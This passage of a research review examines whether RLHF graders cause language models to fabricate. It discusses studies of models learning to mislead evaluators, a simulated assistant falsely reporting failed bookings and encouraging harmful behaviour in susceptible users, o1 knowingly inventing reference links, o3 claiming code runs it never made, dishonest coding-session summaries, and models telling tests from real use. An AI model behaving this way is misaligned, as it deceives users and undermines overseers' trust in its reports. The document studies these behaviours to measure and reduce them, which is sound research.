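A model can become less calibrated and still make fewer false statements, so fabrication has to be measured separately. Early results were mixed. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, reported that the model invented information 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and a version with supervised fine-tuning alone invented information even less often. RLHF therefore seems to have reversed part of the gain, although graders preferred the version trained with both overall.

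Newer results are also mixed. In Leng and colleagues' ordinary RLHF run, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.1% to 46.5% when the model answered directly, and was almost unchanged when it reasoned first. TruthfulQA measures resistance to popular misconceptions, so it provides little evidence about invented details.

The biography test by Becker and colleagues comes closer to measuring fabrication, and OLMo 3 7B became more cautious and more accurate on it after preference training. Preference training also made Tülu 3 more cautious on most kinds of unanswerable question. Neither model learned from a separate reward model, but the incentive is the same. One would expect these results if honest responses won most of the relevant comparisons, but neither experiment measured how often they won.

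In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that RLHF rewards an answer for seeming reliable, whether or not the answer is true, and that confident fabrication therefore results from the structure of the method. He calls the output "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. One of his examples is a model that predicts when a parcel will arrive without any shipping data.

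This argument holds for a grader who never detects a falsehood, because true and false answers earn the same reward when d is zero. But real graders catch some errors, and Sharma and colleagues found that people prefer truthful responses, other things being equal. The reward therefore depends partly on truth, and a high enough detection rate makes honesty the better policy. DeVilling's account fits false claims about unseen actions much better than it fits errors a grader can easily check.

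Confident errors remain common in current models. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging therefore gave some warning of an error, but 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were wrong, so users could not safely treat a plain statement as a sign of knowledge. The study did not compare models before and after RLHF, so it cannot show how much of this behaviour came from human graders.

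## A disputed experiment on models that mislead their graders

RLHF rewards errors that graders miss, and it would be more worrying if it also made errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. They concluded that RLHF made their models better at convincing people but hardly any better at the tasks. They presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but a re-examination of their code has since cast doubt on part of it.

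The experiment distinguishes three rewards:

- The oracle reward is what the developer really wants, which here means a correct answer.
- The human reward is the approval of a person with limited time.
- The training reward is an automatic imitation of that approval.

The policy trains only on the training reward. If that reward shares the weaknesses of human judgement, a policy that learns to exploit it may also fool people who had no part in its training.

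### The tasks and the evaluators

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. The model could not abstain; it had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO, once against each of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

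The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

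Wen and colleagues hired 35 people on the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. For each task, the evaluators saw answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written them, and were paid more for correct verdicts. They had 3 minutes for a reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes roughly a quarter of an hour, so those judging reading answers only had time to search it for the relevant parts.

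| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts by evaluators | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, the reading model was right about half the time both before and after training, which is what random guessing between the two options would achieve. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' verdicts were less accurate than random guessing.

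The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In its first row, evaluators caught 59% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 35% afterwards, the kind of drop predicted in the previous section.

The evaluators do not seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes for reading answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for more than 70% of the evaluators in each reading condition and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. With so few programmers, the increase in their error rate only just reached statistical significance.

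### Invented evidence and code that passed simple tests

Both versions of the reading model fabricated evidence. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and people found the fabricated evidence more convincing.

One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. The earlier model gave general reasons for the wrong answer. The later one supported the same answer with quotations full of economic statistics, including an estimate of how much open access would add to Australia's GDP. Wen and colleagues describe these statistics as fabricated, but an evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing with the answer.

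In the programming task, incorrect programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those written after RLHF could pass all three to five. The policy had never seen these tests, so it had learned something general about the checks people make.

The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one pair of incorrect programs, the earlier one passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the later one only 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the mistake in the earlier program because the relevant check was in a separate function. They could not follow the later program, so they relied on their own tests and accepted it.

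As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models directly for correct answers. These models gave more correct answers, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. The effect therefore seems to come from flaws in the training reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. But the control cannot show whether ordinary RLHF has the same flaws, which is the question in dispute.

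### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment but found problems in its code. They presented their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* at ICLR in 2026.

The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument but not the passage, so they could not tell accurate quotations from invented ones. The code also cut the passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before the policy saw it. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text was enough to settle each question, and it judged the text insufficient in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so these estimates are probably about right.

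A policy in that position cannot learn to answer most questions correctly, though it can learn to argue well for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the training reward rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original paper. They also noticed that the policy had come to give the same letter in about 98% of its responses, A in some runs and B in others.

They then repeated the run with the general reward model and gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 cannot take in such long texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the prompts to describe a checker that marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the passage word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. (Their training curves give 36% and 70%, and early in training some responses ran out of room before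 reaching an answer.)

To separate the effect of the passage from that of the other changes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage from the reward model and again gave the policy only a shortened version. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the passage. However, they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as reward rising at the expense of accuracy.

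They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but restoring that flaw did not bring the hacking back. They did not test the new model and the new prompts separately, but one or both must have made the difference. The original finding is evidently fragile, since it disappeared under changes that left the worst flaw in place. However, Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that the training reward rises without a similar gain in correctness, not that accuracy falls. A run in which the policy learns almost nothing about the right answers could still fit it.

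The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens and limited the policy's programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs encouraged dense code that people find hard to read, but they doubt that the two limits explain most of the programming result.

### The original authors' reply

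Wen and colleagues replied in the version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They wrote that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to simulate people who don't have time to check a long text. Earlier studies of how people can supervise models that know more than they do had also kept the text from the judges. They defended the shortened passages by pointing out that popular training software commonly truncates inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They still consider the result unintended because they never instructed a model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception, but they accept that people may reasonably disagree about where to draw that line.

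The comparison with hurried graders has some merit, because a grader who never opens a source cannot recognise an invented quotation any better than one who has no source. But hurried graders who have the passage do catch some errors. Before RLHF, Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught more than half of the wrong answers in three minutes. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. They could not read the whole story, but a tool showed them which quotations were genuine, and in some conditions they also heard from an opposing debater. The reward model had neither kind of help.

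The graders' limited time also doesn't explain why the policy should see only a fragment of the passage. A developer who wants correct answers about a document would normally give the model the whole document, even if the graders will only skim it. Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper never mentions these choices. That is slightly unfair, because an appendix lists the inputs for each stage of training and the passage is not among them. Still, a reader would have had little reason to suspect that the policy was answering questions about a text it had mostly not seen.

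### What survives the re-examination

Each corrected run needed eight large graphics processors for about three days, and Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget. They did not repeat the human study, correct the run with the task-specific reward model, or correct the programming run. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% therefore comes from a condition they criticised but did not rerun. They argue that a policy must learn to exploit the reward model before it can fool people in the same way, so a corrected run without reward hacking should not mislead anyone. This argument is plausible, but nobody has shown the corrected model's answers to human evaluators.

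The human measurements still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Those models' wrong answers convinced more people after training, and the evaluators had the passage even though the reward model did not. It is unclear whether normal use of RLHF would produce such a model.

In the reading task, honesty had almost no chance of being rewarded. The policy usually could not find the answer and could not say so, and the reward model could not check quotations. In the break-even calculation from the previous section, this corresponds to a detection rate near zero for any plausible quotation and no reward for "I don't know". One would expect fabrication under these conditions even if the graders were careful. Developers can avoid these conditions for questions about a supplied document, but similar ones can arise elsewhere. For example, an assistant whose search has failed may lack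 the text it needs, and its grader may not open the sources.

The programming result is stronger because the policy received most of the problems in full and its programs passed tests that people wrote independently. But the training reward came from two automatic tests chosen to imitate what evaluators do, so the result is evidence about incomplete automatic checks as much as about reward models trained on human preferences.

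### An assistant that can see the facts

A fairer test of human grading would give the model the facts and hide them only from the grader. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with an assistant for an online shop. The assistant can see a table of eight features for each of three products, though a feature is sometimes listed as "not specified". The customer sees the prices and asks for a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen.

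A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations. In the standard training, it chose at the end of the conversation, before finding out whether the product met its needs. The training data contained 10,000 of these comparisons.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then measured what the assistant claimed about the cheapest product. They built three versions of 1,200 shopping scenarios, changing only whether that product had the requested feature. The table gives the share of responses in which the assistant claimed the product had the feature, before and after RLHF.

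| Requested feature in the assistant's product data | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

In the second row, an honest assistant would have said that it did not know. In the third row, the false claim contradicts information in the assistant's prompt, so a truncated input cannot be the cause. After training, the assistant recommended the product in much the same way whatever its data contained.

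These large effects come from an artificial setting. A language model supplied the preferences, another language model classified the assistant's claims, and the training covered only one kind of conversation, in which good news pleases the customer. The same kind of training barely changed Llama 3 8B's average score on a general hallucination benchmark, which fell from 0.44 to 0.43 (higher is better).

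*Machine Bullshit* also reports increases in four types of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and statements that are true but create a false impression, but this evidence is weaker. The increases were between 27% and 58% in the shop but only about 4–10% on two other sets of prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini assigned the labels, and when people labelled the same kind of material, they agreed with one another at a rate close to chance. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-wrote, warns that unclear concepts and weak experimental designs lead researchers to overinterpret studies of deception in models. That criticism applies more to a label such as "empty rhetoric" than to a count of how often an assistant claimed that a product had a feature its data marked as absent.

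The shop experiment also included a second version of the training, in which the simulated customer learned whether its purchase met the requirement before giving feedback. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants, using preset questions and prepared answers.

| Assistant trained on feedback given | Rating before learning the outcome (of 5) | Rating afterwards | Regret rate |
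|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product. Real people rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned the outcome, so a developer relying on their immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Because both assistants started from the same model and learned the same task, the comparison is good evidence that hiding the facts from the grader caused much of the harm. It does not show how often real graders are so poorly informed.

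### False reports of a booking

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the grader cannot see what the model did. An assistant tries to book something for a user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error only the assistant can see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. The researchers converted the users' reactions to thumbs up or down and trained Llama 3 8B on these ratings over several rounds.

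The assistant soon learned to report that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether the user should travel, or asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book. The theory of graders with partial information leaves out such false accounts of unseen actions. Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

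After GPT-4o-mini filtered problematic conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped inventing successful bookings but more often steered users away from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. A filter that detects false statements can miss this kind of evasion.

Feedback from users also allows a model to treat people differently. Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users gave a thumbs up when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify those users from their background details and encourage them, while responding properly to the rest. Ordinary RLHF gives a model less opportunity to do this, because it usually has no information about the paid grader who will judge its answer. Chandna and colleagues also rely on this distinction between users and paid graders. They accept that training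 on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' results reveal much about training on paid graders' judgements.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users in their experiments, and cited Wen and colleagues' human study to make the simulations more credible. Carroll, who co-led the simulation work, later helped challenge the human study. The simulations still show that a model can learn to make false reports when they earn approval, but they provide no separate evidence about how often real people would approve of such reports.

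Of the training runs described here, only those for the reading task used reward models trained on real people's judgements. In the original version, those reward models did not receive the passage. The corrected run by Chandna and colleagues is the closest to normal practice, and in that run the policy became more accurate. No one has yet measured whether people would find its remaining errors harder to catch than those it made before training.

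## Hallucinations in which the model appears to know the content is false

The assistant in the shop experiment claimed that products had features its own data marked as absent. But a model can have information without using it, and it may recall a fact in one conversation and not in the next, so researchers need a way to test whether it knew that a statement was false. They look for three kinds of evidence:

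- The reasoning text admits it. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this text sometimes states that the model is making something up.
- The model answers correctly when someone asks in a different way.
- The model's internal activity differs between true and false statements, so a probe can tell them apart.

A fabrication can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A model might invent a quotation with no sign of doubt in its reasoning, yet call the same quotation fake when someone asks about it in a new conversation.

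A model without web access may have good evidence that it can't look up a web address, but no evidence that the address it has written is wrong. Presenting the address as real is still misleading, but it is a weaker case of knowing fabrication than contradicting a stored fact, because the address might exist.

### References that o1 could not look up

The first large search for admissions in reasoning text appears in OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024 for o1-preview, an early version of the model. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning and final answers of 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts and flag those in which the model knowingly gave false information or left out something crucial. In December, OpenAI (2024) published a new card with figures for the finished o1.

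| | o1-preview (September) | o1 (December) |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged responses | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
| Intentional hallucinations | 389 (0.38%) | 43 (0.04%) |
| Unintentional hallucinations | 183 (0.18%) | – |
| Overconfident answers | 18 (0.02%) | – |
| Hallucinated policies | – | 91 (0.09%) |
| Other | 221 (0.22%) | 46 (0.04%) |

OpenAI calls a hallucination intentional when the model made something up and its reasoning contains evidence that it was aware of this. Most cases came from requests for articles, websites or books that the model could not easily check without a search tool. In one case, a user discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. The model's reasoning included the words "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". Its answer listed twelve references with links and summaries, and according to OpenAI none of them existed.

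The overconfident answers are a milder case. One user wanted a word that fitted six clues. In its reasoning, the model settled on "magic" but also considered "battle" and "hope", and noted that someone would need to verify the answer. It then answered "magic" without mentioning the alternatives or the need to verify it. The model had reason to doubt its answer, but not to believe it was false.

The rates are low partly because they are shares of all responses, and most prompts don't ask for references. If one prompt in a hundred had asked for them, and all 389 of o1-preview's intentional hallucinations had come from those prompts, the model would have knowingly invented references in 38% of its responses to them.

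The monitor classified 92% of a small test set correctly. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary responses must be far below 8%, because a rate of 8% would have produced about 8,000 false alarms. The monitor could still have missed many real cases. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss a fabrication that leaves no sign in the reasoning text.

The drop from 389 cases to 43 looks like a large improvement, but the comparison is not clean. OpenAI changed its categories between the two cards, and the December card gives the rates as o1's while still describing the responses as o1-preview's. One of its examples is also less convincing than the brownie links. OpenAI says that o1's reasoning suggests it knew it could not find or make up references on X-ray optics, but the published excerpt contains no such admission. It simply starts listing papers, complete with volume and page numbers. OpenAI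 searched for the first and could not find it. (OpenAI shortened the excerpt, so the admission may have been in the part it removed.)

Readers disagreed even about the brownie case. In the forum discussion *Why is o1 so deceptive*, one participant pointed out that the website in the first link exists and has many brownie recipes, and that the related model GPT-4o seemed to treat the address as real when he asked about it. On this view, o1-preview may not have known that the link was fake. The opposing argument is that, if asked, the model would have said that the user wanted real references. Both points can be true. The reasoning text is good evidence that the model could not check its links, but weak evidence that it could tell any particular link was false.

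### Actions that o3 had not taken

False claims about a model's own actions are easier to judge because the conversation usually contains a record of what the model did. If a model claims to have run code but had no tool for running it, its own input contains the evidence that the claim is false.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported many such claims in April 2025 after testing a pre-release version of o3. The model claimed to have run Python code, which it could not do, and in some conversations it claimed to have used its own laptop. In one case it gave a number that it claimed to have tested and found to be prime. When the user objected that the number was not prime, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake and did not disclose that it had never run a test. Transluce also found that false claims of having used a code tool were more common in OpenAI's reasoning models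 than in its GPT models.

Transluce proposed several causes in training. Rewards for correct final answers may encourage guessing. Graders may reward claims they can't check. A model trained with a code tool may act as if it has the tool even when it doesn't. Finally, the system removes the model's reasoning text from the conversation after each turn, so when a user later asks how the model reached its answer, it no longer has the record and may invent a plausible account.

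Transluce offered these as hypotheses and did not test them by training models. The hypotheses also differ in whether they imply that the model knows its statement is false. If the system has deleted the reasoning, a model that gives a false account of it is fabricating, but not knowingly, because it no longer has the information it would need to correct the account. That explanation does not apply to the claim about the laptop.

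### Newer models

Developers now test for this kind of false report. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, models in one test had to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and some features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

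These rates can't be compared with the 0.04% for o1, because that figure covers all kinds of prompts and Anthropic's test is designed to produce the problem. The session that the model has to summarise includes the failures, so a clean summary contradicts information the model was given. The model could have overlooked a failed test in a long record, but such oversights alone would have to be very common to explain a rate of 65%.

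On broader measures, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did markedly better on hallucination than Sonnet 4.6, and that its internal activity can largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Such a model might be more honest in tests than elsewhere, though Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

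Another approach is to ask the model afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five hallucination tests.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
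| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed in about 21% of the cases where it had done nothing wrong, so roughly one confession in five was false. (The four figures add up to 95.3%, so these shares are approximate.)

The test does not show that the model was aware of 93% of its hallucinations when it wrote them. The model can read its finished answer when it confesses, and recognising a false statement is often easier than avoiding one, so a confession shows only that the information was available afterwards. Some confessions may also come from a general readiness to admit fault, as the false ones suggest.

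The wording of the follow-up question also matters. DeVilling describes a commercial model that gave the exact time in Tokyo. When the user asked whether the model was sure and added that it had no real-time access, it agreed and apologised. The user's question contained the answer, so the apology may reflect the model's tendency to agree with users. A fairer test would ask in a new conversation, without a hint, whether the model has access to a clock.

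A model's account of its own motives is even weaker evidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation. If a model says it invented a source to please the user, that explanation may also be made up.

### Right answers to the same question

The second test needs a model that reliably gives the right answer under one prompt and a wrong answer under another. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected trivia questions and search queries that a model answered correctly on every attempt. They then put the same questions inside a longer prompt and kept those the model now got wrong. They measured the model's certainty, for example by the probability it assigned to the first token of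 its answer.

Between 10% and 40% of these errors were confident, meaning that the model's certainty was above the cut-off that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. With Mistral 7B on trivia, 28% of the questions that produced a confident error under at least one of two prompts did so under both, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors.

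In one of the two prompts, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, the model answers as Bob, one of two students taking a hard test. The prompt says that Alice, the other student, is smarter, that Bob only needs to pass, and that guessing is better than leaving a question blank. A good imitation of Bob would get some questions wrong on purpose, so errors under this prompt may show role-play more than a failure to use knowledge. The child's prompt has less of this problem, and it also produced confident errors.

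Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested whether models' errors differ internally depending on whether the model has the relevant knowledge. They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push its answers towards the truth. Steering can only bring out facts the model has stored. It corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly elsewhere, but less than 8% of the errors on questions it had never answered correctly.

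That gap supports the distinction, but steering left at least 78% of the errors in the first group uncorrected. Either the method is crude or a model that can give an answer under one prompt cannot always retrieve it under another. Simhi and colleagues also count any answer that differs from the official one as a hallucination, and most of the errors they count are ordinary wrong answers to short questions, which are very different from an invented reference list.

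### Internal signs of truth and falsehood

Several studies have found that a model's internal activity differs between right and wrong answers. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, found such differences between genuine and fabricated answers in Meta's LLaMA models. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied how much a probe could learn from these differences.

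Probes trained to predict whether an answer was correct worked best when applied to the model's internal activity at the answer itself. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that is the activity at the word "Hartford", not at the end. On trivia, the probe ranked a right answer from Mistral 7B above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the best method that used only output probabilities. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 83% and 79%.

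Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. On trivia questions that the model usually but not always got wrong, this sometimes raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. The probe helped most when the model did not favor the right answer. Something in the model's activity therefore distinguished the right answer from the others, even though the model seldom gave it.

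This is better evidence of unused information than a single right answer under another prompt, but it has three weaknesses:

- The probe reads each answer as the model writes it. The signal may appear only once the answer is on the page, too late to prevent it. (A weaker signal does appear just after the question, which seems to indicate whether the model can answer it at all.)
- Persistent errors are the hardest to see. Probes were good at recognising questions on which the model would give many different answers, with ranking scores of 84–90%. For questions on which it would keep repeating the same wrong answer, the scores were 59–67%, where chance gives 50%.
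- The probes mostly failed on new tasks. A probe trained on factual recall worked on other factual questions, but across different skills it rarely did better than the model's output probabilities.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had already found the same lack of transfer in probes that detect hallucinations in text based on a supplied source. The paper suggests that each probe may have learned quirks of its own data, or that there may be no consistent signal of hallucination to find. If a model had one general representation of "this is false", a good probe for it should work on trivia, arithmetic and summaries alike. The evidence so far favours several narrower signals, which makes it harder to say that a model knows, in anything like the human sense, that its statement is false.

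### When a familiar name switches off caution

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. By default, a question activates a group of internal features that lead the model to say it lacks information. Other features respond to familiar subjects, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, and suppress this default, so the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" does not activate these features, so the model declines to name his sport.

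Anthropic confirmed this by artificially activating the features for familiar subjects, which made the model say that Batkin played chess. Ferrando et al. (2024) had already found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and used them to make a model refuse questions about subjects it knew.

The mechanism can misfire without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the model's default of declining to answer, although the model could not recall one of his papers. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined.

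In such a case, the signal for whether the model knows the subject wrongly indicates that it does, so the model starts to answer and fills the gap in its knowledge with something plausible. Nothing in this mechanism marks the answer as false, so the model is mistaking the subject for one it knows rather than deciding to say something it knows is untrue.

The second test for knowing fabrication, asking differently, can detect what a model has stored but can't show whether the model used it. In the same example, the model might well list the real authors if someone asked who wrote the famous paper. It would then pass the test, although that information may have played no part in its original answer.

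Another of Anthropic's examples is more like o3's invented actions. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation. They could have missed one, because their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. If there was no calculation, Claude had no information about the true value that its answer could contradict, and the false part was its claim to have calculated the answer.

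### Whether the grader is the cause

Both versions of the o1 card suggest that deception could emerge from reward hacking during RLHF. A model optimised for user satisfaction might learn to give overly agreeable or inaccurate answers. Consistent with this, OpenAI's monitor found no case in which the model deceived users for any purpose other than satisfying their request. A grader who misses fabrications rewards them, even when the model can tell that they are false.

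But an incentive is not proof of a cause, and at least four other explanations fit much of the evidence.

The simplest explanation is imitation of human text, since training text is full of reference lists and of people reporting that they ran some code. Simhi and colleagues found that models with only pretraining, which involves no grader, made confident errors despite having the relevant knowledge, so grading is not necessary for errors of that kind. But their instruction-tuned models were more confident in their errors. Under the child's prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9. Later training seems to have added to the problem, though not necessarily through graders' mistakes.

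A model may also make further false statements to support one it has already written, which researchers call snowballing. Anthropic saw a similar tendency towards consistency in a model that had been tricked into starting instructions for a bomb and stopped only when it reached the end of a sentence. Snowballing could explain why o3 defended its invented calculations so elaborately, but not why it made the first false claim.

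Training can also create pressure to complete the task. If the model could fulfil nearly every request in training, it may have learned to produce whatever the user asks for, and may fabricate a result when the request is impossible. Even a perfectly accurate grader could teach this habit, for example with maths problems that all have answers.

Finally, the reasoning text may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, as OpenAI itself warns. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in schools. Internally, it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately. When Anthropic's researchers gave it a wrong hint for a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and presented the steps as a derivation. A line about formatting plausible links might likewise be a by-product rather than the cause of the links.

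Researchers could tell these apart by training copies of one model on the same prompts, including many requests for sources or test results that the model cannot supply. The copies would differ only in the share of fabrications that the grader catches, say 0%, 50% and 100%. The researchers would count fabrications and apply all three tests of knowledge before and after training, with probes fitted in advance.

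If grading is a cause, models should knowingly fabricate more often than they did at the start when the grader catches few cases. A drop in fabrication when the grader catches every case would be less informative, because accurate penalties could remove the behaviour whatever its cause. If imitation is the only cause, all the copies should start at about the same rate as the base model, and a lenient grader should not increase that rate.

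Further tests on the finished models could separate the remaining explanations:

| Change to the test | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Start the answer with an honest first sentence | Fabrication drops, which points to commitment to earlier text |
| State that it is fine not to complete the task | Fabrication drops, which points to pressure to complete it |
| Delete or reverse the admission in the reasoning text | The answer stays the same, which suggests that the text did not produce it |

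Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment. The shop experiment and Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task come closest. In both, false claims became much more common when the reward did not depend on the truth, so grading can cause a model to contradict information it has. Neither study involved invented references or human graders, so they don't show how much of the behaviour of o1 and o3 came from grading.

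Reasoning text might eventually provide more direct evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. If fabrications were more common in responses with such reasoning, and became rarer when researchers removed it, that would be stronger evidence that grading contributes to them. A lack of such reasoning would prove little, because a reward can strengthen a habit even if the model never mentions the grader.

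### Lying, bullshit or neither

Writers disagree about what to call these cases. Lying, in the ordinary sense, requires believing that a statement is false and intending to make someone else believe it. OpenAI's phrase "intentional hallucinations" seems to imply both the belief and the intention, although its definition requires only evidence of awareness in the reasoning text. Simhi and colleagues call errors despite knowledge "dishonest", but they mean only that the answer does not match what the model has stored, a standard that would also apply to a student who forgets a date under exam pressure.

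DeVilling rejects the charge that language models lie. He follows Frankfurt, who holds that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not. Bullshit also imitates the tone of someone with good grounds for a claim. DeVilling argues that a system can produce bullshit without having any beliefs or intentions, and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". In one of his examples, a user asked a coding assistant for help with a made-up software library. The assistant wrote plausible code for it and added that the library was significantly faster than the standard one.

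His argument implies that calibration alone may not fix the problem. A model could be right on 70% of the answers to which it internally assigns 70% confidence, and still mislead readers by stating every one of them as fact. He therefore wants graders to reward wording that matches the evidence.

Others doubt that either word applies. Gunkel, whom DeVilling cites, describes language models as producing meaning from differences between words, without referring to the world. Such a system could neither lie about the facts nor be indifferent to them. This view is hard to reconcile with the probes, which detect at least some activity that depends on whether a factual answer is true. Orgad and colleagues more cautiously note that terms such as "confabulation" and "fabrication" can suggest intention, and that it is disputed whether language models have any.

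Part of the disagreement is testable, because lying and indifference should produce different behaviour. A liar has to avoid the true answer, so what they say depends on the facts, whereas a bullshitter would say much the same thing whatever the facts were, as the shop assistants did after RLHF. The brownie links from o1-preview also look more like indifference, since the model's reasoning focused on a plausible format and included little about whether any page existed.

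The excuses that o3 gave when challenged are harder to classify. They helped hide a false claim, as a liar's excuses would, but a model that was only continuing its earlier story could have written the same words.

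## Giving the grader better means of checking

Rewarding a model for abstaining works only if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. An answer key makes that easy for short questions, but nobody has a key for a four-paragraph biography or for a model's report that its tests passed. For such outputs, the break-even calculation shows that a developer can remove the incentive to fabricate either by helping the grader catch enough fabrications or by making the reward for an honest admission large enough.

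### Answers with quotations attached

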